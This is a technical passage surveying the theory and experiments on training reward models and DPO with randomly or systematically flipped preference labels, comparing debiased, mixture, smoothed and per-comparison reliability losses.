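The two bounds agree on how the error depends on n and d and, up to a constant, on ε. The squared upper bound contains 1/(1−2ε)², which is at most five times the bracket in the lower bound. The biggest gap is the factor 1/γ, which appears only in the upper bound. This factor is 57 if margins can reach 4 and about 3,000 if they can reach 8. Chowdhury and colleagues name a milder dependence on the largest margin as a goal for future work.

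Randomly flipping labels to protect privacy adds error that shrinks like 1/√n. If a trusted party holds the clean labels and instead adds noise once, to the training objective, the additional error shrinks faster, like 1/n.

### The narrower bound for the mixture

For the mixture likelihood, the 2023 paper proves a bound only when the flip rate is low enough, and the printed condition doesn't match the proof. The printed condition is b > M, where M is twice the product of the limits on the lengths of an output's feature vector and the weight vector. The factor of two appears because the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either.

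The proof needs b > 2M. It relies on the loss being convex for both possible labels at every allowed margin. The mixture loss is convex only for signed margins above −b/2, and a label can contradict a margin of size M, so M has to be below b/2. The exact region of convexity therefore supports the condition in the proof. The printed one would be correct if the limit on features applied to the differences within pairs, as the paper assumes in another passage. The choice matters a good deal:

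| Largest margin M | Flip rates allowed by b > M | Flip rates allowed by b > 2M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 26.9% | below 11.9% |
| 2 | below 11.9% | below 1.8% |
| 4 | below 1.8% | below 0.03% |

The bound is weak even where it applies. With margins of at most 1 and 5% flips, the factor that depends on the flip rate is about 90 for the mixture, using the condition in the proof, and 1.11 for the debiased loss. But the mixture does better than the debiased loss in large samples. Its larger factor doesn't show that it needs more data. The proof assumes convexity for every single label because that is convenient, but an estimator can do well without it.

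### The sample multiplier

In 2024 the robust DPO paper by Chowdhury and colleagues extended the debiased result to DPO. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features, apart from the normalising constant, the error in the weights is at most of the order of

1/(γβ(1−2ε)) · √(d/n),

where γ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function and β is the weight on drifting from the reference policy. Since the error falls with √n, cancelling a factor of 1/(1−2ε) takes 1/(1−2ε)² times as many comparisons. That multiplier is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%.

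For neural networks that aren't linear in their weights, the theorem has extra terms that depend on the network's curvature and don't shrink as n grows, so it doesn't prove consistency for the models people train.

Developers care less about errors in the weights than about how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy. The 2024 bound on this loss also shrinks like 1/√n, but only if the feature differences in the data vary in every direction. Otherwise it has an extra term that shrinks like n^(−1/4), and halving that term takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for a 1/√n term. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, improved the rate to 1/√n by reducing both RLHF and DPO to logistic regression with noisy labels. They keep the linear assumptions, and their bound still depends on how well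 the reference policy's answers cover the features that matter for the best policy.

A large multiplier may reduce the final reward less than its size suggests. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the gain from training on a reward model grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as long as the policy is allowed to drift far enough from the reference. If the only effect of flips were to reduce 300,000 comparisons to an effective 12,000 (a multiplier of 25), the gain would fall by about 14%. With a multiplier of 1.6, it would fall by about 2%. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiments behind the law used Bradley–Terry noise without flips.

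### How much one comparison is worth

The factor 1/(1−2ε)² is the ratio of two upper bounds, which need not equal the ratio of the numbers of comparisons required. Fisher information, which measures how precisely a label determines an unknown quantity, gives a more direct answer. With many independent labels, the variance of the best estimate is one divided by their total information.

For one comparison with true margin Δ, let q = ε + (1−2ε)σ(Δ) be the probability that the recorded label favours the first output, and let s = σ(Δ)σ(−Δ) be the slope of the logistic function there. The information that a yes-or-no label carries about Δ is the squared rate at which q changes with Δ, divided by the variance of the label:

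I = (1−2ε)² s² / [q(1−q)].

Without flips, q(1−q) equals s and the information is just s. With flips, expanding the product gives q(1−q) = ε(1−ε) + (1−2ε)² s. Dividing the clean information by the noisy information then gives the number of flipped-label comparisons that are worth one clean comparison:

multiplier = 1 + ε(1−ε) / [(1−2ε)² s].

At Δ = 0, the slope s is 1/4 and the multiplier reduces to 1/(1−2ε)². At larger margins, s is smaller, so the multiplier is higher.

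| Flip rate | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 | Δ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 176 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 420 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 26 | 1,327 |
| 40% | 25 | 32 | 58 | 341 | about 17,900 |

Without flipped labels, the margin of a lopsided pair can be estimated from how often labels favor the lower-scoring response. This happens 1.8% of the time at a margin of 4 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the rates become 11.4% and 10.5%, which are much harder to tell apart.

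The published multiplier leaves this out because the bound for clean labels is loose. If all margins are near M, the number of clean comparisons needed grows as 1/γ, but the upper bound grows as 1/γ². With flips, the number needed does grow as 1/γ². Dividing one bound by the other cancels the γ's and leaves only 1/(1−2ε)².

A real dataset contains a range of margins, so its overall multiplier lies between the columns. The multiplier also depends on the loss. In one example, the reward has one feature with a true weight of 1, the outputs differ by 1 unit in half of the comparisons and by 4 units in the other half, and 10% of labels are flipped. In large samples, the mixture loss needs 3.3 times as many comparisons as the logistic loss on clean labels, and the debiased loss needs 6.0 times as many, whereas the usual formula gives a multiplier of 1.6.

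The debiased loss does worse here because it weights the lopsided pairs as if their labels were clean. A flipped label on one of those pairs pulls the estimate strongly, and the pull is multiplied by four because the outputs differ by 4 units. The correction removes this effect only on average. Minimizing the mixture loss is maximum likelihood estimation on the recorded labels, and in large samples no standard estimator has lower variance. When every pair has the same margin, the two losses are equally precise.

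### The charge of bias

In the earlier worked example, the expected mixture loss and the expected logistic loss on clean labels are both lowest at a margin of 2.20, so they lead to the same reward, which is what matters. The robust DPO paper objects to the mixture loss because of the bias described earlier and because the log-odds of the recorded label differ from those of the intended one. Both observations are true. In the example, the lowest expected loss is 0.405 for the mixture and 0.325 for the logistic loss on clean labels, and the log-odds are 1.82 for the recorded label and 2.20 for the intended one. But a model of recorded labels should give the log-odds of recorded labels, and the difference in lowest loss doesn't change the margin at which it occurs.

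The same holds for any pair if ε is correct, because only the true margin gives each recorded label its actual probability. The true reward therefore minimises the expected mixture loss on every pair. If the feature differences vary in every direction, it is the only reward that does so.

An unbiased loss can still produce biased weights. For example, ordinary logistic regression on clean labels tends to overestimate the size of its weights in small samples, even though its loss is unbiased.

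The main drawback of the mixture loss is that it is non-convex. With a linear reward, unlimited data and the right ε, however, it has no false minimum for gradient descent to get stuck in. As the weights move in a straight line from any wrong values to the true ones, every margin moves steadily towards its true value. Every predicted probability therefore moves towards the actual one, and the expected loss on each pair falls or stays the same. The loss can still have long stretches that are almost flat, and false minima can appear when the sample is small, as in the earlier example with four comparisons. The argument also fails for a neural network, because moving its weights in a straight line doesn't move the margins steadily.

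### Direction and scale

If the only effect of random flips on plain Bradley–Terry training were to shrink all the weights by the same factor, the ranking of outputs would not change and a developer could often ignore the flips. According to Luo and colleagues, this requires that the chance of a flip be below 1/2 and the same for every comparison, and that the distribution of feature differences be rotationally symmetric, meaning it looks the same from every direction.

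To see why, split each feature difference into a part along the true weights and a part at right angles to them. The recorded label depends only on the first part. By symmetry, whatever the first part is, the second is equally likely to point in either of two opposite directions. Using the second part in the fitted reward would therefore add variation to the margins that is unrelated to the labels. Because the logistic loss is convex, this variation can only raise the expected loss. The best fit therefore gives the second part no weight and points in the true direction, with weights smaller than the true ones.

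In Luo and colleagues' simulations with random flips, debiasing again improved the scale of the fitted weights but not their direction. It reduced the relative error in the weights from 0.632 to 0.406, but the average angle between the fitted and true weights stayed at 0.383.

Even random flips can change the ranking when the features of real outputs are not symmetric, as they need not be. Suppose some pairs differ only in a first feature and the rest only in a second, by 1 unit each, and the true weights are 4 and 1. With 5% flips, the plain fit gives 2.65 and 0.89, as calculated earlier. If one output is 1 unit ahead of another on the first feature and 3.5 units behind on the second, its true margin is 0.5 but its fitted margin is −0.45, so the model ranks the wrong output higher. The mixture and debiased losses with the right ε would recover both weights. The ranking is also less distorted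 when all margins are small, since flips then shrink them all by nearly the same factor, 1−2ε.

Flips that depend on features do more damage. Suppose only quality matters, the better answer always has a margin of 2, and it is the longer answer in half of the pairs. With 10% flips everywhere, the plain fit gives quality a weight of 1.42 instead of 2 and length a weight of zero. Now suppose that labels never flip when the better answer is longer, but 20% flip when it is shorter, so the overall rate is still 10%. The plain fit now gives quality a weight of 1.49 and length a weight of 0.51, and more data won't correct these weights.

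A correction that assumes a uniform flip rate makes this worse. With ε set to 10%, the mixture and debiased losses both give quality a weight of 2.50 and length a weight of 1.20. This spreads the scores out again, but length now counts for 48% as much as quality, compared with 34% in the plain fit. The correction treats 10% of the labels on each kind of pair as flips, which is too many where the better answer is longer and too few where it is shorter.

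### A consistency theorem for a fixed share of flips

Luo and colleagues (2026) prove a result that allows a fixed share of the labels to be flipped, without requiring the flips to be random or their rate to be known. They note that the closest earlier guarantee, for a method called R3M, required the number of flipped labels to grow more slowly than the dataset, so the flipped share had to approach zero. That condition is unrealistic because real annotators don't become more accurate as a developer collects more labels.

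RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means the label is trusted, 1/2 means it is uninformative, and 0 means it is reversed. It first fits the model with all weights at 1. It then divides the margins by a measure of their spread, lowers the weight of any comparison whose label contradicts the model by more than a set cut-off, refits, and repeats. A penalty on the weights keeps most of them at exactly 1.

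The theorem states that after any fixed number of passes, the angle between the fitted and true weights goes to zero as n grows, and so does the average error in the reliability weights. The share of flips that the method misses and the share of clean labels that it flags also go to zero. It requires the following:

- The reward is linear with a fixed number of bounded features, and each comparison's features are an independent draw from a smooth distribution.
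- Few pairs lie close to a tie, and rotating the weights by some angle changes the preferred output on at least a proportional share of pairs.
- Every label is either faithful or reversed. Which ones are reversed may depend on the features, but not on the labels people meant to give.
- The true margins grow faster than log n.
- The cut-off shrinks to zero, and the direction of the initial fit is already consistent.

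The last two assumptions are the most restrictive. When margins reach log n, Bradley–Terry randomness produces only about one contrary label in the whole dataset, so almost every other contradiction is a flip. The theorem requires margins beyond that because flips on closer pairs are too hard to detect from a single label. But margins don't grow as more comparisons of the same kind are collected, and many pairs in preference data have margins far below log n.

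Because the theorem requires a good initial fit, it shows that RW-DPO can keep a good direction, not that it can find one. The bound on the angle grows by a factor of at least 3.4 with each pass, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that more passes improve the direction. Luo and colleagues expect plain DPO to provide a good start when flips are random and the features are symmetric, although they don't prove this for growing margins. They also give a case where it fails. If labels are flipped exactly where the true reward disagrees with some other reward, the recorded labels follow the other reward, so plain training moves towards it and RW-DPO stays nearby.

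The guarantee covers the direction but not the scale. Flips on close pairs can bias the scale. Every experimental setting that Luo and colleagues report violates one of the theorem's tuning conditions. An extension covers some of those settings, but not the ones they used for language models.

### Unknown rates and separate annotators

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no error bound for a Bradley–Terry reward model with an unknown flip rate, or with a separate unknown rate for each annotator. The nearest results are for modified versions of the problem.

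Shejole and colleagues point out that Crowd-BT came without theoretical guarantees, and they prove some for a different model, in which each annotator's competence multiplies the difference in scores, Δ. Their EM algorithm raises the likelihood at every iteration and converges to a stationary point, though that point could still be far from the true scores. Given enough comparisons, every local minimum of the problem it solves within an iteration is close to the global minimum. The proof uses the fact that the products of competences and scores form a rank-one matrix. It doesn't carry over directly to flip rates, because there the annotator's term multiplies tanh(Δ/2) instead of Δ.

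*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that when annotators differ in reliability, modelling the differences gives more precise scores in large samples than assuming that everyone is equally reliable. Its model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic curve and does not express reliability as a flip rate, so the result supports the general idea behind Crowd-BT but does not cover Crowd-BT itself.

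Zhou and colleagues add an adversary who can inspect the data and change a limited share of the labels, on top of known privacy flips. They find that the adversary does more harm by acting after the flips. For example, with a single pair and a privacy budget of 1, correcting for the flips means dividing by 1−2ε = 0.46. If the adversary changes 2% of the labels after the flips, the correction magnifies the change to 4.3 percentage points. If the adversary acts first, the flips shrink the change and the correction only restores it to 2 points.

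Classical theory shows that maximum likelihood is consistent for the reward and all the flip rates if the model is correct and identifiable and a fixed set of annotators each give more and more labels. But large datasets usually grow by adding annotators. If each new annotator gives only 40 labels, most estimates of individual flip rates never become precise, and the classical argument doesn't guarantee that the reward estimate is consistent.

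Fisher information can be used to calculate how many more comparisons are needed when a single unknown flip rate ε must be estimated from the same labels. In the example with margins of 1 and 4 and 10% flips, estimating both the weight and the rate takes 2.1 times as many comparisons as estimating the weight with the rate known. With margins of 1 and 2, it takes 26 times as many.

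## Experiments with deliberately flipped labels

Experimenters who flip labels themselves know which ones they flipped, so they can measure how much each loss function reduces the resulting errors. In a simulation, they also know the true reward. An existing dataset may already contain wrong labels, so experimenters who use one know only the rate of flips they added, not the total rate.

The experimenter also chooses the pattern of the flips, usually flipping each label independently at one fixed rate. The mixture and debiased losses assume exactly this pattern. A good result therefore shows that the correction works when its assumption is true, but it doesn't show whether annotators make mistakes this way.

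### Simulated comparisons

Luo and colleagues compared the losses on simulated data with a linear reward. They drew the features from a normal distribution and the clean labels from the Bradley–Terry model, then reversed 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels at random. The datasets had 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and 10 or 50 features, and the true margins had a standard deviation of 1, 1.5 or 2.5. They ran each of the 12 combinations 100 times at every flip rate. The table gives the relative error, which is the distance between the fitted and true weights divided by the length of the true weights.

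| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | Average, 10–40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 | 0.632 |
| Smoothed | 0.239 | 0.443 | 0.612 | 0.756 | 0.884 | 0.674 |
| Debiased | 0.445 | 0.219 | 0.303 | 0.436 | 0.667 | 0.406 |
| Mixture | 0.311 | 0.212 | 0.289 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.385 |
| RW-DPO | 0.178 | 0.227 | 0.285 | 0.398 | 0.612 | 0.381 |

Most of the plain loss's error comes from weights that are too small. When margins are modest, random flips multiply the fitted weights by roughly 1−2ε. At a flip rate of 40%, that factor is 0.2, so shrinkage alone produces a relative error of 0.8. The mixture and debiased losses undo much of the shrinkage. The smoothed loss shrinks the weights further and does worse than the plain loss at every flip rate.

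The direction of the fitted weights hardly changes from one loss to another. Their average angle from the true weights is 0.383 radians for the plain loss, 0.383 for the debiased loss and 0.374 for the mixture. Random flips don't bias the direction when the features are symmetric, but they make it noisier, since the angle on clean labels is only 0.150. If the features vary equally in every direction, the share of pairs a fit misorders is the angle divided by π. Flips then raise that share from about 5% to about 12%. The mixture lowers it by only a fraction of a percentage point, roughly as much as 5% more comparisons would with the plain loss, because the flips have destroyed the rest of the information.

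Nearly all of the improvement in relative error could come from rescaling the weights by a single constant. A fit at angle φ from the true weights has a relative error of at least sin φ, and multiplying its weights by the right constant brings the error down to that minimum. For the plain fits this minimum averages at most sin 0.383, or 0.374, which is lower than the average of every method in the table. Choosing the constant perfectly would require the true weights, but a few hundred clean comparisons should give a decent estimate. Each simulated dataset contained 400 or 1,600 clean comparisons, which Luo and colleagues used for something else.

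### Tuning on clean labels

They set aside 20% of each dataset, with its clean labels, for validation, and chose each method's constants, such as the assumed flip rate, to minimise logistic loss on those comparisons. This helps the corrections a great deal, because logistic loss on clean labels is lowest when the margins have the right scale, so minimising it leads to a flip rate that restores that scale. With flipped validation labels, the same procedure would have favoured the shrunken margins of the plain fit. The mixture's average of 0.385 therefore applies to a developer who has some error-free labels, which human preference data rarely include.

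On clean labels, shown in the first column of the table, the mixture and debiased losses have much larger errors than the plain loss. The candidate flip rates presumably didn't include zero, because both losses are identical to the plain loss at that rate, and clean validation data would usually have led to choosing it. Both losses even did better on data with 10% flips than on clean data, which suggests that the lowest candidate was well above zero. The extra error therefore comes from requiring a positive rate, and a developer with clean validation data would avoid most of it by allowing a rate of zero.

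RW-DPO, which gives each comparison its own reliability weight, has the lowest average error. It beats the mixture by only 0.0039 (standard error 0.0008), but the lead is consistent across repetitions. Luo and colleagues also tuned it more, trying 18 combinations of two constants but only three to seven values for each baseline. When they tuned only one of its constants, over six values, its average error rose to 0.393, slightly worse than the mixture's. RW-DPO has a clearer advantage on clean data, where its error is 0.178, because it gives full weight to labels that agree with the model.

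### Flips on easy pairs and flips with a bias

The mixture differs from the debiased loss mainly on labels that strongly contradict the model, and the first simulation had few pairs with margins large enough for that. Luo and colleagues also ran a design with much larger margins (a standard deviation of 4) and flipped only pairs whose true margin was at least 3.5 in absolute value. These flips made up 5% or 10% of all labels. In a third design, the features were skewed, and a flip was more likely when a pair scored high on a feature unrelated to the true reward. The table gives the average angle between the estimated and true weights in each design.

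| Method | Random flips | Flips on easy pairs only | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.383 | 0.150 | 0.591 |
| Debiased | 0.383 | 0.147 | 0.592 |
| Mixture | 0.374 | 0.093 | 0.571 |
| RW-DPO | 0.378 | 0.092 | 0.566 |
| Plain, on clean labels | 0.150 | 0.078 | 0.153 |

The mixture does best when the flips are on easy pairs. It removes about four fifths of the extra angle error that these flips cause, even though it wrongly assumes one flip rate for all pairs. This is the best evidence in these simulations that the mixture can improve a ranking as well as a scale. The flip model was meant for this kind of mistake, a slip on a pair that nobody finds difficult. RW-DPO does equally well and also identifies the flips, flagging 95% of them along with 0.8% of the clean labels. The debiased loss removes almost none of the extra error because it applies the same correction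 to every label.

Flips tied to an irrelevant feature are much harder to correct. The mixture and RW-DPO improve the direction a little at flip rates of 10% to 30%. At 40%, every method ends up more than one radian from the true direction, and no method does better than the plain loss.

### Win rates of language models

In the same paper, Luo and colleagues also ran experiments with DPO on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI feedback, reversed 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random, and trained three times at each rate. They set the flip rate in the debiased and smoothed losses to the share of labels they had reversed. A separate reward model then compared each policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a plain DPO policy trained on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50% means the two policies did equally well.

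| Method, two passes over the data | No planted flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Smoothed DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Debiased DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Debiasing recovers some of the performance lost to flipped labels, while smoothing makes the drop worse. The two methods that treat each comparison separately seem unaffected by flips, and at every flip rate their policies beat plain DPO trained on the original labels.

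PLC-DPO comes from Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*. It treats every label as possibly clean, flipped or tied, where a tie means that the pair says too little about which answer is better. It first standardises the DPO margin m, subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation to get z. The three states then receive the scores

log π_clean + z/τ, log π_flip − z/τ, and log π_tie − |z|/τ′,

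where the π's are starting weights for the states and τ and τ′ control how quickly the scores change with z. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. These weights mix three losses: the ordinary loss, the loss for the reversed label, and a loss that discourages large margins in either direction. Training begins with plain DPO and then brings in the mixed loss gradually, and more strongly for pairs where one state clearly dominates.

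Subtracting the average margin can make a label count as evidence of a flip even when the model gives a higher score to the response labeled as better. For example, if the average margin is 1 with a standard deviation of 1, a label with a margin of 0.5 gets z = −0.5. With equal starting weights and τ = 1, the flipped state would then get 2.7 times the weight of the clean one.

Finding flipped labels probably doesn't explain the steady win rates. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had reversed, so they could calculate how much of each method's total correction went to flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, that share equaled the flip rate at all three rates tested (10%, 20% and 30%), exactly as it would for a method that ignored the labels. (They calculated this from the final model, so it may not describe earlier stages of training.) RW-DPO did better than chance, with 26% to 51% of its correction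 on flipped pairs, but at least half of the labels it flagged were clean. The two methods still reached nearly the same win rates.

Both methods also help when no flips are planted. After one pass over the original labels, PLC-DPO's win rate was 48.5% and RW-DPO's 48.8%, against 37.8% for plain DPO. Some of that gain could come from handling flips already in UltraFeedback. Some could also come from moving the policy further during training, since the win rate is very sensitive to this: a second pass alone lifted plain DPO from 37.8% to 50.0%. The order of the other losses fits this second explanation, because smoothing weakens the effect of every label and debiasing strengthens it, whether or not the label is flipped. Comparing the methods at equal distances from the reference policy would help to separate the two explanations, but Luo and colleagues don't do this. The methods' steadiness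 under planted flips also appeared only after two passes. After one pass, PLC-DPO's win rate fell by about 16 percentage points between no flips and 30% flips, and RW-DPO's by about 17.

Accuracy on clean test comparisons gives nearly the opposite ranking. With 30% flips and two passes, accuracy was 66.9% for smoothed DPO, 65.3% for plain DPO, 64.3% for debiased DPO, 61.2% for RW-DPO and 61.0% for PLC-DPO. Someone who wants a good chatbot may reasonably care more about the win rate, but these experiments give no reason to prefer either per-comparison method to the plain loss for training a reward model to order answers correctly.

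Win rates also depend on the judge. In their own evaluation, with no deliberately flipped labels, Cho and colleagues reported that PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against plain DPO over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The next-best method reached 55.5%. On one of those benchmarks, Vicuna, PLC-DPO's win rate with a 7-billion-parameter model was 76.9%, but it fell to 61.3% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

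### Looking for the exact mixture

The mixture was the strongest of the simple corrections in the simulations, but Luo and colleagues left it out of their language-model runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, did test it, under another name. Their loss is

−log[(e^m + a) / (e^m + 1)], with a = ε/(1−ε).

Multiplying the fraction by 1−ε gives the flip mixture likelihood, so the two losses differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. Wang and colleagues derived the loss differently, by working out which margins the plain loss converges to on flipped labels and building the inverse of that relationship into the loss. They report that their versions for reward models and DPO outperformed state-of-the-art baselines on a range of datasets. They tuned the hyperparameter *a*.

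Wang and colleagues also argue that assuming too high a rate does no harm, and advise setting it high enough to cover the likely noise. Their proof assumes that people always intend to choose the better answer, so every contrary label is a flip. The true margins are then infinite, so the model cannot overestimate them, whatever rate it assumes. The advice fails when choices are random, as in the simulations above, where the mixture's error on clean labels was nearly double that of the plain loss. It is safer for developers who need only a ranking, since inflated margins can leave the order of the answers unchanged.

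Cho and colleagues also tested RE-PO, as a baseline, on data without planted flips. When a dataset has no annotator identities, as here, RE-PO is the mixture with a single learned rate. Its win rate against plain DPO, averaged over seven benchmarks, was 53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 51% for a 2.7-billion-parameter one and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Cho and colleagues are a rival team and may not have tuned RE-PO as carefully as its developers would have. Still, the results don't suggest that the mixture is a reliable improvement on ordinary data.

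### Flips that depend on the answers

Xu and colleagues flipped labels in a pattern. They created a random logistic model of features such as response length, flipped every pair to which it gave a probability of at least 0.8, and adjusted the model until the flips reached the target share. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, with DPO on UltraFeedback, after removing pairs whose answers had similar scores. The table gives accuracy on clean test pairs.

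| Method | No planted flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Smoothed DPO | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| Debiased DPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Mixture with a learned rate for each pair | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

The results were similar for larger models. With 40% flips, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.0% with plain DPO and 78.9% with the learned rates.

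Accuracy can barely fall at 40% flips because the features of a pair determine whether its label is reversed, so a flip model that learns the rule can recover the original labels. This would be impossible if the flips were random. Xu and colleagues model the flips with a logistic regression on features, which is nearly the form of the rule that produced them, though they restricted it to length features in these tests to create some mismatch. The experiment shows that a flip model can learn this kind of pattern from the labels, together with the reward. It doesn't show how much the model would gain on human mistakes, which depends on how well length or similar features predict them.

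The debiased loss does worst at a 40% flip rate, where its accuracy is below chance. A correction that assumes the same flip rate for every group also strengthens the labels in groups where most of them are flipped.

Win rates are again a poor guide to accuracy. When the share of flipped labels increased from 20% to 30%, plain DPO's accuracy fell by three points, while its win rate against the starting model rose from 56% to 65%.

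### Recovering planted reliabilities

A loss can improve the reward without estimating the flip rate correctly, so Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO's estimates directly. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback comparisons with known amounts of added noise. In one version, a single simulated annotator gave all the labels. In another, two simulated annotators each had a copy of the dataset. The first annotator's copy kept its original labels, while the second's received more and more flips. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones in both versions, and with two annotators, the estimate for the first stayed steady while the estimate for the second fell.

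The "true" reliability in this test is the rate of agreement with GPT-4o, a language model that labelled the same pairs. Some disagreement with GPT-4o must come from close calls, which are not flips under the flip model, so the starting level is uncertain. The change caused by reversing labels is known. If agreement starts at 85%, reversing 20% of the labels at random should lower it to 71%. The test is therefore good evidence that RE-PO can detect a difference in reliability, but weaker evidence that its estimates are right in absolute terms.

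The two-annotator version was also easier than most real data. Both annotators labelled the same pairs, so every flip planted in the second copy contradicted a label in the first, and neither annotator had harder pairs. Each also labelled a whole dataset, while a real annotator may give only a few dozen labels. A harder test would give each simulated annotator a small, different set of pairs, with the pairs in some sets much harder to tell apart than in others, and check whether the estimated flip rates still matched the planted ones.

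### The 2024 experiments on film reviews

The first evidence for the debiased loss in preference training came from a much simpler task. Chowdhury and colleagues gave a GPT-2-large model the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews and had it complete each one four times, which makes six pairs per prompt. A sentiment classifier scored the completions from 0 to 1, and the more positive one in each pair was always labeled as better. The researchers dropped pairs whose scores differed by 0.1 or less, flipped 40% of the labels, and trained on 10,000 of the remaining pairs.

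| Average sentiment score | Clean labels, plain loss | Plain | Smoothed | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DPO, after 1,000 steps | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

The reported standard deviations, such as 0.41 around the average of 0.78, are what one would expect if nearly every review scored close to 0 or 1, so the averages are roughly the shares of positive reviews. The standard deviations measure the spread across reviews, not across repeated training runs, so they don't indicate how much the averages would vary by chance. Plain DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600. Given such large swings, the gaps of 0.05 and 0.09 between the plain and smoothed losses mean little, and the loss that scored higher in one row scored lower in the other. The debiased DPO policy scored 0.99 at every checkpoint,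 which is harder to attribute to chance.

In the 2026 runs by Luo and colleagues, debiased DPO with only 30% of labels flipped did much worse than training on clean labels. Flips did far less harm in the film-review task, where the policy had to learn one attribute, positive sentiment, and the classifier's labels contained no Bradley–Terry randomness before the flips. By the usual estimate, a flip rate of 40% multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 25, so the 10,000 comparisons were equivalent to about 400 clean ones, which may well be enough to learn to prefer positive reviews. The score also can't go above 1, so once a policy nearly always writes positive reviews, it no longer reflects further differences in the reward. General helpfulness depends on many attributes, and noise more easily hides the weaker ones.

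Chowdhury and colleagues also trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset of human comparisons of chatbot answers, without adding flips. They tried assumed flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% worked best. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement in win rate over the starting model was 51.2% for the debiased loss, 45.8% for the plain loss and 39.2% for the smoothed loss. Luo and colleagues found the same order when they flipped labels at random. In Xu and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, where the added flips depended on the answers, smoothed DPO's win rate was 9 to 11 percentage points higher than debiased DPO's at every added flip rate.

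## Flip rates estimated from real annotators

Real annotators leave no record of their mistakes, so nobody can compare an estimated flip rate with the true one. The estimate also depends heavily on how the analyst computes the margins. In one materials-science project, the same 3,504 votes gave a flip rate of 5% with one kind of margin and 20% with another.

### Expert votes on crystals

For *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, experts in materials science and condensed-matter physics compared pairs of crystals by their band structures, which are diagrams of the energies electrons can have in a crystal. From each pair, they picked the one with the flatter band near the Fermi level, the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. Excluding ties, the training set has 3,504 votes on 2,953 comparisons, so most comparisons have a single vote, as in ordinary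 reward-modelling data.

The reward model is a neural network that scores crystals. The researchers estimated the flip rate in four steps:

1. They split the comparisons into five parts, keeping all votes on the same comparison together, and trained the network on four of them. This training also produces a flip rate, which they discarded.
2. They froze the network and computed its margins on the fifth part. Each part took a turn as the held-out one.
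3. On the held-out margins they fitted two numbers, the flip rate and a scale that multiplies every margin, because a wrong scale can look like flips.
4. They computed a posterior distribution for ε, which gives the probability of each possible rate in light of the votes, averaging over the remaining uncertainty in the scale.

The prior on the flip rate favours low values and has a mean of 10%. The researchers replaced the log-likelihood with a loss that limits the influence of outliers, and adjusted the width of the posterior to match the estimator's sampling error. The posterior mean is 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the interval doesn't account for error in the fitted reward or correlation between comparisons that share a crystal.

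The higher estimate, 20.0%, comes from approximate margins. The project's crystal generator is a diffusion model, which builds a crystal by removing noise step by step. Nobody can compute the exact probability that such a model produces a given crystal, so the usual adaptation of DPO replaces the margin with a random approximation based on a single denoising step. Random error can make a close pair look lopsided, and ordinary contrary votes on that pair then look like flips. On part of the votes, the approximate margins gave a flip rate of 6.8% on the training comparisons and 30.4% on held-out ones, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the comparisons are held out.

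### Recovering planted flips

The researchers tested the method on 2,714 comparisons with labels from a hand-made bandwidth score. The score is the smallest energy width among the bands that stay within 0.2 electronvolts of the Fermi level over at least half of the diagram, so a lower score means a flatter band. They reversed a known share of these labels at random and ran the same estimation.

| Planted flips | Estimate, exact margins | Estimate, approximate margins |
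|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% |

With exact margins, the estimated flip rates are within two percentage points of the planted rate when that rate is 10% or lower, but almost eight points too high when it is 20%. The 95% intervals contain the planted rate in all three cases with flips. When the planted rate is zero, the estimate has to be slightly too high because the posterior covers only positive rates.

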